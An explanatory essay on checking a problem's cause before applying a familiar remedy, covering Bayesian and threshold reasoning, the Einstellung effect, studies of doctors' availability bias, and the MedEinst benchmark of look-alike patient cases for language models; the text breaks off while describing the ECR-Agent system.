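# Training agents to check the cause before applying a familiar remedy

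## When a familiar remedy fits the symptoms but not the cause

People who repair machines, treat patients or keep computer services running often choose a familiar remedy, meaning a fix that worked the last time they saw similar symptoms. This usually works, because similar symptoms mostly come from the same cause. When the cause is different, the remedy may do nothing or do harm. Psychologists have studied habits of this kind since the 1940s, and medical researchers have studied them in doctors. More recently, AI researchers have begun to test whether AI agents (language models that choose their own next step and can operate tools) make the same mistake when they diagnose and repair faults, and whether training can prevent it.

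Watering a wilting houseplant can revive it or harm it, depending on why it wilted. Leaves wilt when the roots cannot supply them with enough water. According to Iowa State University Extension's *Why is my houseplant wilting?*, this can happen because the soil is dry, or because it has stayed wet for so long that some roots have rotted and the rest cannot take up enough water. Iowa State University Extension's *Diagnosing Houseplant Problems Related to Poor Culture* warns that wilting caused by rot prompts the owner to water again, which makes the rot worse. An owner can avoid this by feeling the soil an inch or two down before watering.

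### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Wilting is a symptom, an observable sign that something has gone wrong. A root cause is the earliest condition someone could have acted on in the chain leading to the problem. For a rotting plant, that might be a pot with no drainage hole.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) define the root cause of a computer failure in nearly the same way and give an example. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps data in memory without limit. The program has to keep pausing to free memory, which slows payments. The checkout system retries the slow payments, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alert goes off. The alert is a symptom, and the root cause is in the release. Restarting the service may shorten the delays for a while but leaves the fault in place, while going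 back to the previous version removes it. Engineers call either action mitigation if it restores service or function, whether or not anyone has found the root cause.

A slow service can have many other causes, such as a network rule or another service it depends on. A look-alike case shares most of its visible features with a familiar case but has a different cause. Telling the two apart requires a discriminating finding, which is an observation much more likely under one candidate cause than under another. Slow payments don't distinguish between the causes, since every candidate produces them. Memory use that starts climbing at the moment of the release would be a discriminating finding, and so would damp soil under a wilting plant.

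Zhao and colleagues point out that a stored remedy that was safe when an engineer wrote it down can also become unsafe after the system changes. For now, a human usually has to act on an AI system's diagnosis before any repair happens. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only gave advice, six chose their own queries but could not change anything, and two could change the system they worked on, within narrow limits.

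### How one finding can outweigh a strong expectation

Suppose that in one home nine out of ten wilting plants have turned out to be thirsty. The owner has good reason to expect thirst again, at odds of 9 to 1. Then the owner feels the soil and finds it damp. Suppose also that damp soil is 20 times likelier with a rotting plant than with a thirsty one. (It can occur with a thirsty one if, say, someone else watered it an hour ago.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

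odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding under one cause divided by its probability under the other. For thirst against rot it is 1/20, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 20. The probability of thirst is then 9/29, or about 31%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose that of 1,000 wilting plants, 900 are thirsty and 100 are rotting. If the soil is damp for 4% of the thirsty plants and 80% of the rotting ones, then 36 thirsty plants and 80 rotting plants have damp soil. So 36 of the 116 plants with damp soil are thirsty, which is again 31%.

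Weaker evidence moves the odds less. *Bayes at the Bedside* (Zettl and Hecker, 2026) gives the example of a blood test for patients with multiple sclerosis, in which a raised value is 2.7 times as likely when the disease is active as when it is not. A raised value increases the probability of active disease from 30% to about 54%. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the usual cause, a finding of the same strength against it still leaves it 77% likely.

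Both inputs to the formula can be wrong. Availability bias, the tendency to judge a cause likely because an example comes easily to mind, distorts the starting odds. The likelihood ratio tends to overstate the strength of the evidence when researchers have measured it on clear-cut cases, and look-alike cases are almost by definition not clear-cut. Zettl and Hecker note that studies of their blood test that compare plainly active disease with plainly stable disease may overstate how well the test separates the patients in between.

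### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and sometimes money, and a short calculation shows when it is worth doing. Let p be the probability of the usual cause, B the benefit of applying the familiar remedy when it is right, and H the harm of applying it when it is wrong. Let c be the total loss from checking, including the loss from delay. In an outage, the loss from delay can be large enough that engineers act before they know the cause. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

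Suppose first that the check is perfect. Someone who acts at once can expect pB − (1−p)H. Someone who checks first applies the remedy only when it is right, and can expect pB − c. The benefit pB appears in both and cancels, so checking is better when

c < (1−p)H

Suppose H = 100 and c = 5. If the usual cause is 90% likely, acting without checking has an expected harm of 10, which is more than c, so checking is better. If it is 98% likely, the expected harm is only 2, so acting without checking is better. The two options are equal at 95%. If the other cause has its own remedy, H should also include the harm to the patient, plant or service from not getting it.

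Real checks make mistakes of two kinds. Let s be the true-positive rate, the share of usual-cause cases in which the check correctly confirms the usual cause. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of other cases in which it wrongly confirms the usual cause. Someone who follows the check can now expect spB − f(1−p)H − c. Subtracting the value of acting at once gives the gain from checking:

(1−f)(1−p)H − (1−s)pB − c

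The first term is the harm the check averts by catching most of the cases where the remedy is wrong. The second is the benefit lost in the few cases where it blocks a remedy that would have worked. With H = 100, B = 20, c = 5, s = 0.95, f = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the gain is 9 − 0.9 − 5 = 3.1. The check is still worth making, though a perfect one would gain 5.

Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities that separate withholding treatment, testing, and treating without a test. With the numbers above, it is best to do nothing when the probability of the usual cause is below about 52%, to check between 52% and 93%, and to act at once above 93%. If the check carried no burden, the range for checking would widen to between 34% and 99%. These wider limits match the equations in de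 Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, which leave out the burden of testing.

When no check is available, the choice is between applying the remedy and doing nothing. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum probability of the usual cause that justifies the remedy as 1/(1 + B/H), which here comes to 83%. A finding can therefore rule out the remedy even when the usual cause is still the most likely one. It only has to lower the probability from 90% to below 83%, and a finding slightly more than 1.8 times as likely under the other cause does that. Someone who asks only which cause is most likely would apply the remedy at 77%, and on these numbers would be wrong to.

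Sometimes it is much better to apply the remedy without checking the cause. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated when to test feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso before treating them for malaria. They estimated that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five who have it, while the drug kills at most one patient in 10,000. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63% of fevers in these children. Missing a case was so much worse than treating a child unnecessarily that they recommended treatment without a test. Among patients aged five or over, malaria caused 25% of fevers in the same season and was far less deadly, and testing first was the best option if financial costs were excluded.

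In this calculation, the harm of a wrong treatment, H, includes deaths from the drug and, in a second version, its price. It leaves out what happens to a child whose fever has another serious cause that nobody goes on to look for. This omission makes acting at once look safer than it is, and it is easy to make with any remedy that seems harmless.

People do not arrive at these thresholds by instinct. The calculated threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis is around 2% to 3%, according to de Rooij and colleagues, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%, perhaps because they give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Setting the threshold too high is the opposite error to applying a remedy too soon, so a general instruction to be more careful would not help everyone. The formula is also biased. It treats a check as a yes or no, but many checks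 give a graded reading, and Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification leads to too little testing.

### Why practice and training strengthen the habit

If an agent trains on 1,000 repair cases and 950 have the usual cause, it can score 95% by always applying the familiar remedy without checking. Learning to check can add at most five percentage points. If the training also penalises extra steps or time, every check lowers the agent's reward in the 950 cases where the familiar remedy was right.

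This kind of score also ignores the size of the harm. With H = 100 and c = 5, a perfect check breaks even when 95% of cases are usual. If the harm doubles to 200, checking every case becomes better than never checking by 5 per case, but an agent that never checks still scores 95%.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, receives a reward for each under a scoring rule, and becomes more likely to produce the responses that earned the most. If the rule rewards only correct repairs, applying the familiar remedy without checking the cause earns a reward in 95 cases out of 100, so training makes the model more likely to do it.

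This argument is about what the score rewards, and a given model may still learn to check the cause. If the agent already has the finding that distinguishes a look-alike from the familiar case, and using it takes no extra effort, the last five points are easy to gain. The problem is worst when the agent has to look for that finding. A test with the same mix of cases as training won't reveal the problem, because an agent that never checks will still score 95%. If half the test cases are look-alikes, that agent's score falls to 50%.

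Psychologists have watched the habit form in people within a single session. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off A once and C twice. Luchins gave one group several practice problems that could all be solved this way, as B − A − 2C, followed by problems that also had an easier solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, for example, the practised method works, but so does adding A and C. Most of the practised group kept using the long method, while nearly everyone in a group without the practice used the short one. Psychologists call this tendency to persist with a practised solution when the problem calls for another the Einstellung effect, from a German word for attitude or setting.

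In those problems the habit only wastes effort. Luchins also included what researchers call an extinction problem, in which the practised method fails, and this is closer to a look-alike case. In an example from *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 units and the target is 6. The practised method gives 9, but subtracting the third jar from the first gives 6. Ellis and Reingold (2014) note in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* that many people who have practised the old method declare such problems unsolvable, while people without that practice solve them quickly.

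Luchins believed that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009) by giving 81 students 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Among those with no practice, 95% solved the extinction problem, as did everyone with five or ten practice problems, but only 75% solved it after 20 and 43% after 40. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the downward trend was statistically significant. Students with more practice also finished their last practice problem faster, taking about 18 seconds after 40 problems, compared with 32 seconds for those who did only one. Someone who looked only at the practice problems would have thought the students were improving while they were becoming less flexible.

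Where people look may be part of the explanation. In a study that Ellis and Reingold describe, chess experts who had found a familiar five-move checkmate said they were searching for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the familiar solution. Pressure makes a familiar method harder to drop. When Luchins gave schoolchildren the jar problems as a speed test that would count towards their grades, only three of 98 solved the extinction problem, compared with about four in ten without the pressure. A warning helps some people. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution. He called habit dangerous only when "the habit masters the individual", as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

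Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, extends the idea to experts and to AI systems that pass each problem to a specialised component. Mars argues that sound expertise becomes a liability when a new problem resembles the old ones but has a different causal structure, and predicts that experts will then do worse than novices. Mars offers no new data but does name a condition that the water-jar problems lack, delayed feedback. Anyone who pours out 9 units instead of 6 can see the mistake at once, whereas a wrong repair may look like a success for days.

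A steroid cream calms many itchy rashes, so it is an obvious thing to try on ringworm, a fungal infection of the skin. According to Cleveland Clinic's *how to cure ringworm*, the cream can make the rash look better in the short term, but it probably makes the infection worse and changes the rash's appearance, which can make it harder to diagnose. The short-term improvement gives the patient a reason to apply more. CDC's *Treatment of Ringworm* advises against using over-the-counter steroid creams on any undiagnosed rash.

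## Doctors trained to tell look-alike diseases apart

A doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis will often choose the wrong remedy too. Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, can cause the same chronic diarrhoea as inflammatory bowel disease, but the first calls for a change of diet and the second usually for drugs that reduce inflammation in the gut. Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues in Rotterdam have used such look-alike diseases to study when a recent case misleads a doctor and what training might prevent it. In their experiments, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) diagnosed patients from written descriptions called vignettes, but were not scored on treatment.

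### One recent case, then a second look

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) reported an experiment with 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were right. They then diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions. Four of these had similar findings to an earlier case but a different cause, so a resident who still had the earlier case in mind might repeat its diagnosis.

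The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases, scoring 1.55 out of 4 compared with 2.19 on the other four. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as when they had not seen the matching case. The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the rest. Across all 36 residents, a recent similar case made no significant difference. With only 18 people in each year, some of the difference between the years may be due to chance.

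In the last phase the residents diagnosed the four look-alike cases again, using deliberate reflection. In this procedure the doctor goes back to the case, writes down the findings that support the first diagnosis and those that conflict with it, does the same for other possible diagnoses, and then decides. Scores rose from 1.55 to 2.03 among the second-years and from 2.03 to 2.31 among the first-years. No group reviewed the cases again without the procedure, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time.

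Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by John Wong and Stephen Pauker, one of the two doctors who derived the testing thresholds in 1980. They objected that doctors can reflect only selectively because it takes time, and that the experiment did not show how to tell when a useful shortcut has become a bias.

Reading about a disease may be enough to trigger the bias, without seeing a patient. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other one. Reflection raised the lower score to 0.71.

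### Teaching the differences a week ahead

Reflection helps only doctors who stop to do it. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) looked for training that would still work a week later without a reminder. They recruited 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals, seven fewer than planned.

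The training took two hours. Each resident worked on one group of diseases, either causes of chronic diarrhoea or causes of jaundice (yellowing of the skin and eyes), and chance decided which. For each vignette the resident wrote down a diagnosis, turned the page and found a table of alternatives. The exercise then had five steps:

1. List the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that it should have produced but that are absent.
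2. Do the same for every alternative.
3. Rate how likely each diagnosis is.
4. Underline the findings that several diagnoses share, and circle those that belong to only one.
5. List the discriminating findings.

The residents then received the same booklet with the tables filled in by four experienced internists, and marked the discriminating findings they had overlooked.

A week later, the residents took part in what the researchers presented as a separate study. They read five vignettes with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely it was to be correct. Four were included to disguise the purpose. The fifth was the misleading case, which described either inflammatory bowel disease or acute viral hepatitis, a liver infection that can cause jaundice. Residents were again assigned at random to one or the other. Later in the same session, they were all tested on the same six new patients. Three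 seemed to have inflammatory bowel disease and three seemed to have hepatitis, but none had either disease. Two internists scored each diagnosis as 1, 0.5 or 0 without knowing which training the resident had received.

When patients' illnesses resembled a disease the residents had just read about, residents who had trained on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40, while those who had trained on the other group scored 0.24 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.27). Residents with the relevant training also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often, an average of 0.30 times in three patients compared with 0.60.

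On the other three patients, the same two sets of residents scored 0.36 and 0.41, which is not a significant difference. These two numbers are easy to misread. Because each resident had trained on only one group of diseases, the residents who scored 0.36 were now facing the diseases they had not practised, and those who scored 0.41 were facing the ones they had. The results are clearer when sorted by what each resident had practised:

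| | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Had just read about a look-alike disease | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Mamede and colleagues trained each resident on one group of diseases because they expected any protection to depend on knowing those particular diseases. This also made the comparison demanding, because the residents who scored 0.24 had done the same two-hour exercise, with the same five steps and kind of feedback, but on diseases other than the ones tested. If the exercise had taught a strong general habit of looking for contrary findings, it should have helped them too. The trial had no group without training, so a small general benefit is possible. The test patients also had diseases that the training had covered, so nobody knows whether a resident trained on jaundice would do better with a cause of jaundice left out of the exercise.

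Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training counteracted availability bias. The table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that practice made residents better at the diseases they had practised, with or without a misleading case beforehand. Training was worth 0.16 after a misleading case and 0.05 without one. To show that it worked against the bias in particular, the gap between those two gains would have to be larger than chance could easily produce. Rearranging the terms gives

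(0.40 − 0.24) − (0.41 − 0.36) = (0.40 + 0.36) − (0.24 + 0.41) = 0.11

The middle expression compares the two groups of residents across all six patients, and the trial did test that comparison. The groups averaged 0.38 and 0.33 (p = 0.17), so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. The evidence that the training improved diagnosis is therefore stronger than the evidence that it specifically blocked the bias. The comparison of 0.40 with 0.24 was one of several follow-ups to the main analysis.

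Even the trained residents missed 60% of the available marks, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. Residents without the relevant training who had just read the misleading case missed 76%. They gave the misleading diagnosis to only one patient in five, so most of their mistakes were of other kinds.

### Doctors who already knew the differences

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, measured what residents already knew instead of teaching them. After reading misleading cases and diagnosing eight patients, 62 residents in Rotterdam took a rapid test. For each disease, they saw 24 findings on a screen, one at a time, and had up to two seconds to decide whether each belonged to the disease. The researchers split the residents into two equal groups by their accuracy on the findings that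 distinguish look-alike diseases.

On the four cases that resembled a recently seen disease, the residents who knew more gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, and those who knew less gave it 0.97 times. On the other four cases, the averages were 0.52 and 0.61, too close to distinguish. The two groups had similar clinical experience, and both spent about 80 seconds on each look-alike case, so longer thought does not explain the difference.

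The evidence for the bias itself was weaker. Across all 62 residents, a recent similar case did not significantly raise the number of these errors. Among those who knew less, the number rose from 0.61 to 0.97, which narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). The residents' knowledge also differed before the study, so the better-informed ones may have differed in other ways. The knowledge test came last, so working through the cases could have affected their answers on it.

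Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, removed that last doubt by testing residents' knowledge a week before giving them the cases. They studied anchoring bias, the tendency to stay with a first impression after later findings have contradicted it. Each of the six cases had two versions, identical except that one included striking but misleading details. Of the 68 residents, those who knew more of the findings that tell the diseases apart fell for the misleading details less often. Without those details, residents who knew more and those who knew fewer did equally well. MedEinst, a test for language models, also uses nearly identical patients, but changes the finding that decides the diagnosis.

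Residents in every group took longer on the misleading versions and felt less sure of their answers. They seem to have sensed that something did not fit. Those who knew how the diseases differ were better able to act on that suspicion.

### When the bias did not appear

Other researchers have had trouble getting a recent case to sway doctors at all. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, with five findings pointing to each. Participants had earlier read a clear case of one of the two. Reading it did not make emergency medicine residents or senior emergency physicians more likely to choose that diagnosis.

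The earlier case, however, helped medical students. They named one of the two fitting diagnoses 73% of the time when they had seen no related case and between 84% and 94% of the time when they had. Even a case of the other disease in the pair helped, perhaps because it reminded them of the whole family of possible causes. A similar effect may explain why the first-year residents in the 2010 experiment did better on look-alike cases.

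In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Staal, Alsma and colleagues followed the 2010 procedure with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, more than three times the original number. They also found no significant bias. They suggest that the residents were already thinking carefully because the cases had so many possible causes.

Staal and colleagues also found that residents took less time on average to reach a correct diagnosis (115 seconds) than a wrong one (129 seconds). Earlier studies had found that faster doctors were right at least as often as slower ones, but this could have been because the better doctors were also faster. Staal and colleagues ruled that explanation out by comparing each resident's correct answers with the same resident's wrong ones. Easy cases are both quicker to solve and more likely to be solved correctly,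 so the result doesn't show that hurrying improves accuracy. The researchers doubt that the easy cases account for the whole difference, because residents were poor judges of how well they had done.

In a few of the cases, doctors did give the misleading diagnosis somewhat more often after seeing a similar case. These errors took 115 seconds, the same as correct answers, while other errors took 136. The numbers are small, and the difference between the two kinds of error was not significant. If the difference is real, a doctor misled by a recent case reaches the wrong answer as quickly as a right one, and the effort involved gives no warning.

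### Slowing down or knowing more

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has long argued that many diagnostic errors start with quick, intuitive judgments that nobody checks. On this view, doctors should learn the common biases and the situations that trigger them, then slow down, consider alternatives and use checklists. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) also discuss forcing functions, which make a doctor consider something before going further, and say that training in critical thinking should begin in medical school. Mamede's later trials favour the rival view.

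Reviews of real errors appear to support Croskerry. Mamede and colleagues describe a review of 100 diagnostic errors in hospitals that attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge and the great majority to faulty reasoning. But reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may find faults they would otherwise have missed. When Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked experts to look for biases in written accounts of how doctors had investigated a case, the experts hardly agreed on which biases were present. They also found twice as many when the account ended in a wrong diagnosis, although the doctor's reasoning was the same.

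Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education in Canada, disagrees. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that knowledge is central to diagnostic skill. Doctors cannot notice that a finding contradicts a diagnosis unless they know what the diagnosis should look like, and thinking for longer will not give them that knowledge. Results from courses about bias have so far supported this view. According to Mamede and colleagues, the courses taught doctors to describe and recognise biases, but the rate of diagnostic errors did not change in any study that measured it.

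Checklists give mixed support to both sides, depending on what is on them. In 2013, Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda found that a checklist of possible diseases for the patient's complaint improved diagnostic accuracy, while a checklist of general questions about thinking, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, brought no significant benefit. A list of diseases makes the doctor pause, as Croskerry recommends, but it also supplies knowledge when the doctor needs it.

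*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends bias training against Norman's criticism and attributes the mixed results partly to problems in how researchers ran the studies. Doctors' reasoning is hard to assess because they reason quickly, rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. A short written test could therefore miss a real improvement. This is a good reason not to treat the failures as conclusive, but it is not evidence that the courses work.

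Deliberate reflection has worked better than courses about bias, but not consistently. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that it improved the diagnosis of skin conditions, although the students' confidence still did not match their accuracy. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no improvement in accuracy. In an experiment on dengue fever described in *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, reflection did not always correct errors caused by availability bias.

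Differences in doctors' knowledge may explain some of this unevenness. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made medical students' diagnoses worse. Reflection involves looking for findings that conflict with the first idea, and students may not yet know enough to recognize them. According to the review, the residents may simply have benefited from having more time.

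Reflection also does not seem to become a habit easily. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, trainee general practitioners studied worked examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases without a prompt to reflect. They were no more accurate than a group that had only practised diagnosing, and they mentioned no more findings that contradicted their diagnosis. The Brazilian residents did benefit after a week, but their training had covered the same diseases as the test.

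This leaves Pauker and Wong's question of how a doctor can know when to slow down. In an earlier experiment by Monteiro's group, residents diagnosed cases quickly and could then go back to any they chose. They were more likely to return to the ones they had got wrong, so they had some sense of which diagnoses were mistaken. But they made errors in half of all the cases and changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those.

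In the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, slowing down on every case raises c, the cost of checking, even in the many cases where the first diagnosis was right. Knowing the findings that tell the diseases apart makes the check more accurate and may take no extra time, as it took none in the two Dutch studies that measured it. For training given in advance, the evidence favours teaching these differences, but it is limited and comes mainly from one training trial and two studies of existing knowledge, all led by Mamede. This teaching is also laborious, because someone has to prepare cases for each group of look-alike diseases, and the effect of a single two-hour session probably wears off. DiagLoop applies a similar idea to machines by training a small language model on faults that look alike.

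### Patients in emergency departments

All of these experiments gave the doctor every finding needed for the diagnosis. In practice, a doctor has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and a wrong first idea can mean that nobody looks for the finding that would tell the diseases apart. Records of real patients provide some evidence of this.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that needs different treatment. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, and in the rest it gave only a complaint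 such as shortness of breath.

Doctors tested 8.8% of patients for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not, after adjustment for differences between the patients. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors who did test for a clot started 15.5 minutes later. They also ordered more of the blood tests used to look for worsening heart failure. They found a clot during the visit in 0.08% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure and in 0.23% of the others. Within 30 days, however, about the same share of each group had a diagnosed clot (1.2% and 1.1%). Ly and colleagues infer that the two groups were equally likely to have a clot but that doctors took longer to find it when the note had already suggested a cause.

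The difference in testing is well supported, but the delay in diagnosis rests on very few patients. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot during roughly two of them, compared with about ten expected from the rate in the other visits. The inference of a delay also assumes that clots found within 30 days were already there at the visit. The notes were not randomly assigned. A nurse may have written "heart failure" because the patient had come in with the same problem many times, or because the patient blamed it and might have told the doctor too. The study could not show whether the delay harmed anyone.

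Availability bias can also lead doctors to test more. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, followed 7,370 doctors in the same hospital system. For ten days after diagnosing a clot in one patient, a doctor tested other patients with shortness of breath more often, by 1.4 percentage points against an average of 9%. Over the following 50 days, the testing rate was not significantly different from usual. The effect seems specific to the disease the doctors had just seen, since they did not order more clot tests after diagnosing a collapsed lung, or more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot.

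A recent case made these doctors more likely to check, the opposite of applying a familiar remedy too soon. Ly could not tell whether they were now testing too much or had tested too little before. A recent case looked harmful in the vignette experiments because the researchers chose test patients for whom the familiar diagnosis was wrong, but in an emergency department the next breathless patient may well have a clot.

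Ly and colleagues propose two remedies, which draw on both sides of the dispute. One is to teach doctors the findings that separate the possible causes of a complaint. The other, which requires no training, is for the note the doctor receives to describe the patient's symptoms without naming a disease.

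## MedEinst: paired patient cases in which one change alters the diagnosis

Patients a doctor has seen earlier can bias the diagnosis of a later one. Language models may be misled in a similar way because they train on large amounts of medical text in which certain symptoms usually go with certain diseases. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models overlook a finding that should change the diagnosis when everything else about the patient looks familiar. The benchmark, named after the Einstellung effect, contains 5,383 pairs of almost identical patients with different diseases. Each pair has a familiar case (the control) and a look-alike case (the trap).

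One familiar case is a 22-year-old man with a sudden stabbing pain on the right side of his chest that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. He smokes, a relative has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and so has he. The correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The look-alike case is identical except that he has had a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) instead of a pneumothorax. Such a clot can break loose and travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism. The model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

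### How Chen and colleagues built the pairs

The patients come from *DDXPlus* (2022), by Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases linked to coughs, sore throats or breathing trouble. Each patient's record lists symptoms, past conditions and possible diagnoses. A commercial diagnostic program scored the diagnoses, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues rescaled the scores to add up to 1, like probabilities. DiagLoop also uses *DDXPlus* to test a trained model.

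Chen and colleagues turned these patients into pairs in four steps:

1. They took 226,814 patients and kept those for whom the scores of the true disease and its closest rival differed by less than half a percentage point.
2. A language model rewrote each patient's list of findings as a first-person account.
3. A language model replaced the discriminating finding. It picked out the phrase that was most typical of the true disease and not typical of the rival, chose a finding of similar weight that was typical of the rival, and rewrote the one sentence to match. It could choose only from DDXPlus's lists of typical findings, a rule intended to stop it inventing medical facts.
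4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case, which went into the benchmark if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs, answering seven yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether both patients were medically plausible and whether the edit was as small as possible. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs passed and that they revised or dropped the others. They also say that a pair had to pass on all seven questions, and that on one question only 94.3% did. These figures can't all be right, because the share of pairs that pass on all seven questions can't exceed the share that pass on any one of them. If 96.1% is instead the average across the seven questions, the share that passed on all seven could be anywhere from 73% to 94%.

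The vote among the three models has a more serious weakness. Each judge saw the intended diagnosis and had to decide whether the altered case made it "a plausible and likely diagnosis", but not whether it had become more likely than the old one. In the case of the 22-year-old, a judge could accept a pulmonary embolism and still rate a collapsed lung just as likely, since he is still a young smoker with an affected relative. A doctor would order a scan before settling on either. Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave every patient a list of possible diagnoses because a conversation often leaves several open until further tests.

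Language models often fail at this kind of edit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to alter clinical questions so that the answer would change, but only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 385 of the failed attempts, the edit did not change the answer. Chen and colleagues used reference lists, a vote and a physicians' review, so this fault should be much less common in their pairs. But if a pair does have it, a model that correctly keeps its diagnosis counts as trapped.

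### Three scores for each model

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. They report three scores for each:

- Baseline accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the model gets the familiar case right.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all pairs in which it gets both cases right.
- The trap rate covers only the pairs in which the familiar case was right. It is the share of these in which the model gives the look-alike the same diagnosis, which is now wrong.

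The trap rate leaves out pairs in which the model misdiagnoses the familiar case, because the model has not shown that it can recognise the disease and its error on the look-alike could come from a lack of knowledge.

The three scores together show what happened in every pair whose familiar case was right:

trapped pairs = baseline accuracy × trap rate

third diagnoses = baseline accuracy − trapped pairs − robust accuracy

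GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a trap rate of 51.87% and a robust accuracy of 15.78%. It got the familiar case right in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Of those 54, it wrongly gave the look-alike the same diagnosis in about 28, got the look-alike right in 16, and gave it a different wrong diagnosis in the other 10.

These third diagnoses lower the trap rate just as correct answers do, so a model can improve its trap rate by making different mistakes.

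### ECR-Agent and the search for discriminating findings

Chen and colleagues also built a system meant to avoid the trap. ECR-Agent, short for Evidence-based Causal Reasoning Agent, takes Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through a fixed series of steps:

1. **Separate intuition from observation.** The model names the five diagnoses that seem likeliest. In a separate pass, it describes the patient without reference to any diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
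2. **Seek discriminating findings.** It searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the candidate diseases from one another, and notes which of them match the patient and which conflict.
3. **Ask what should be present.** It supposes that each disease in turn is the true one, lists the findings that the disease should have produced, and rereads the account for any it has not yet found.
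4. **Penalise what is missing.** An expected finding that is still missing counts against the disease.
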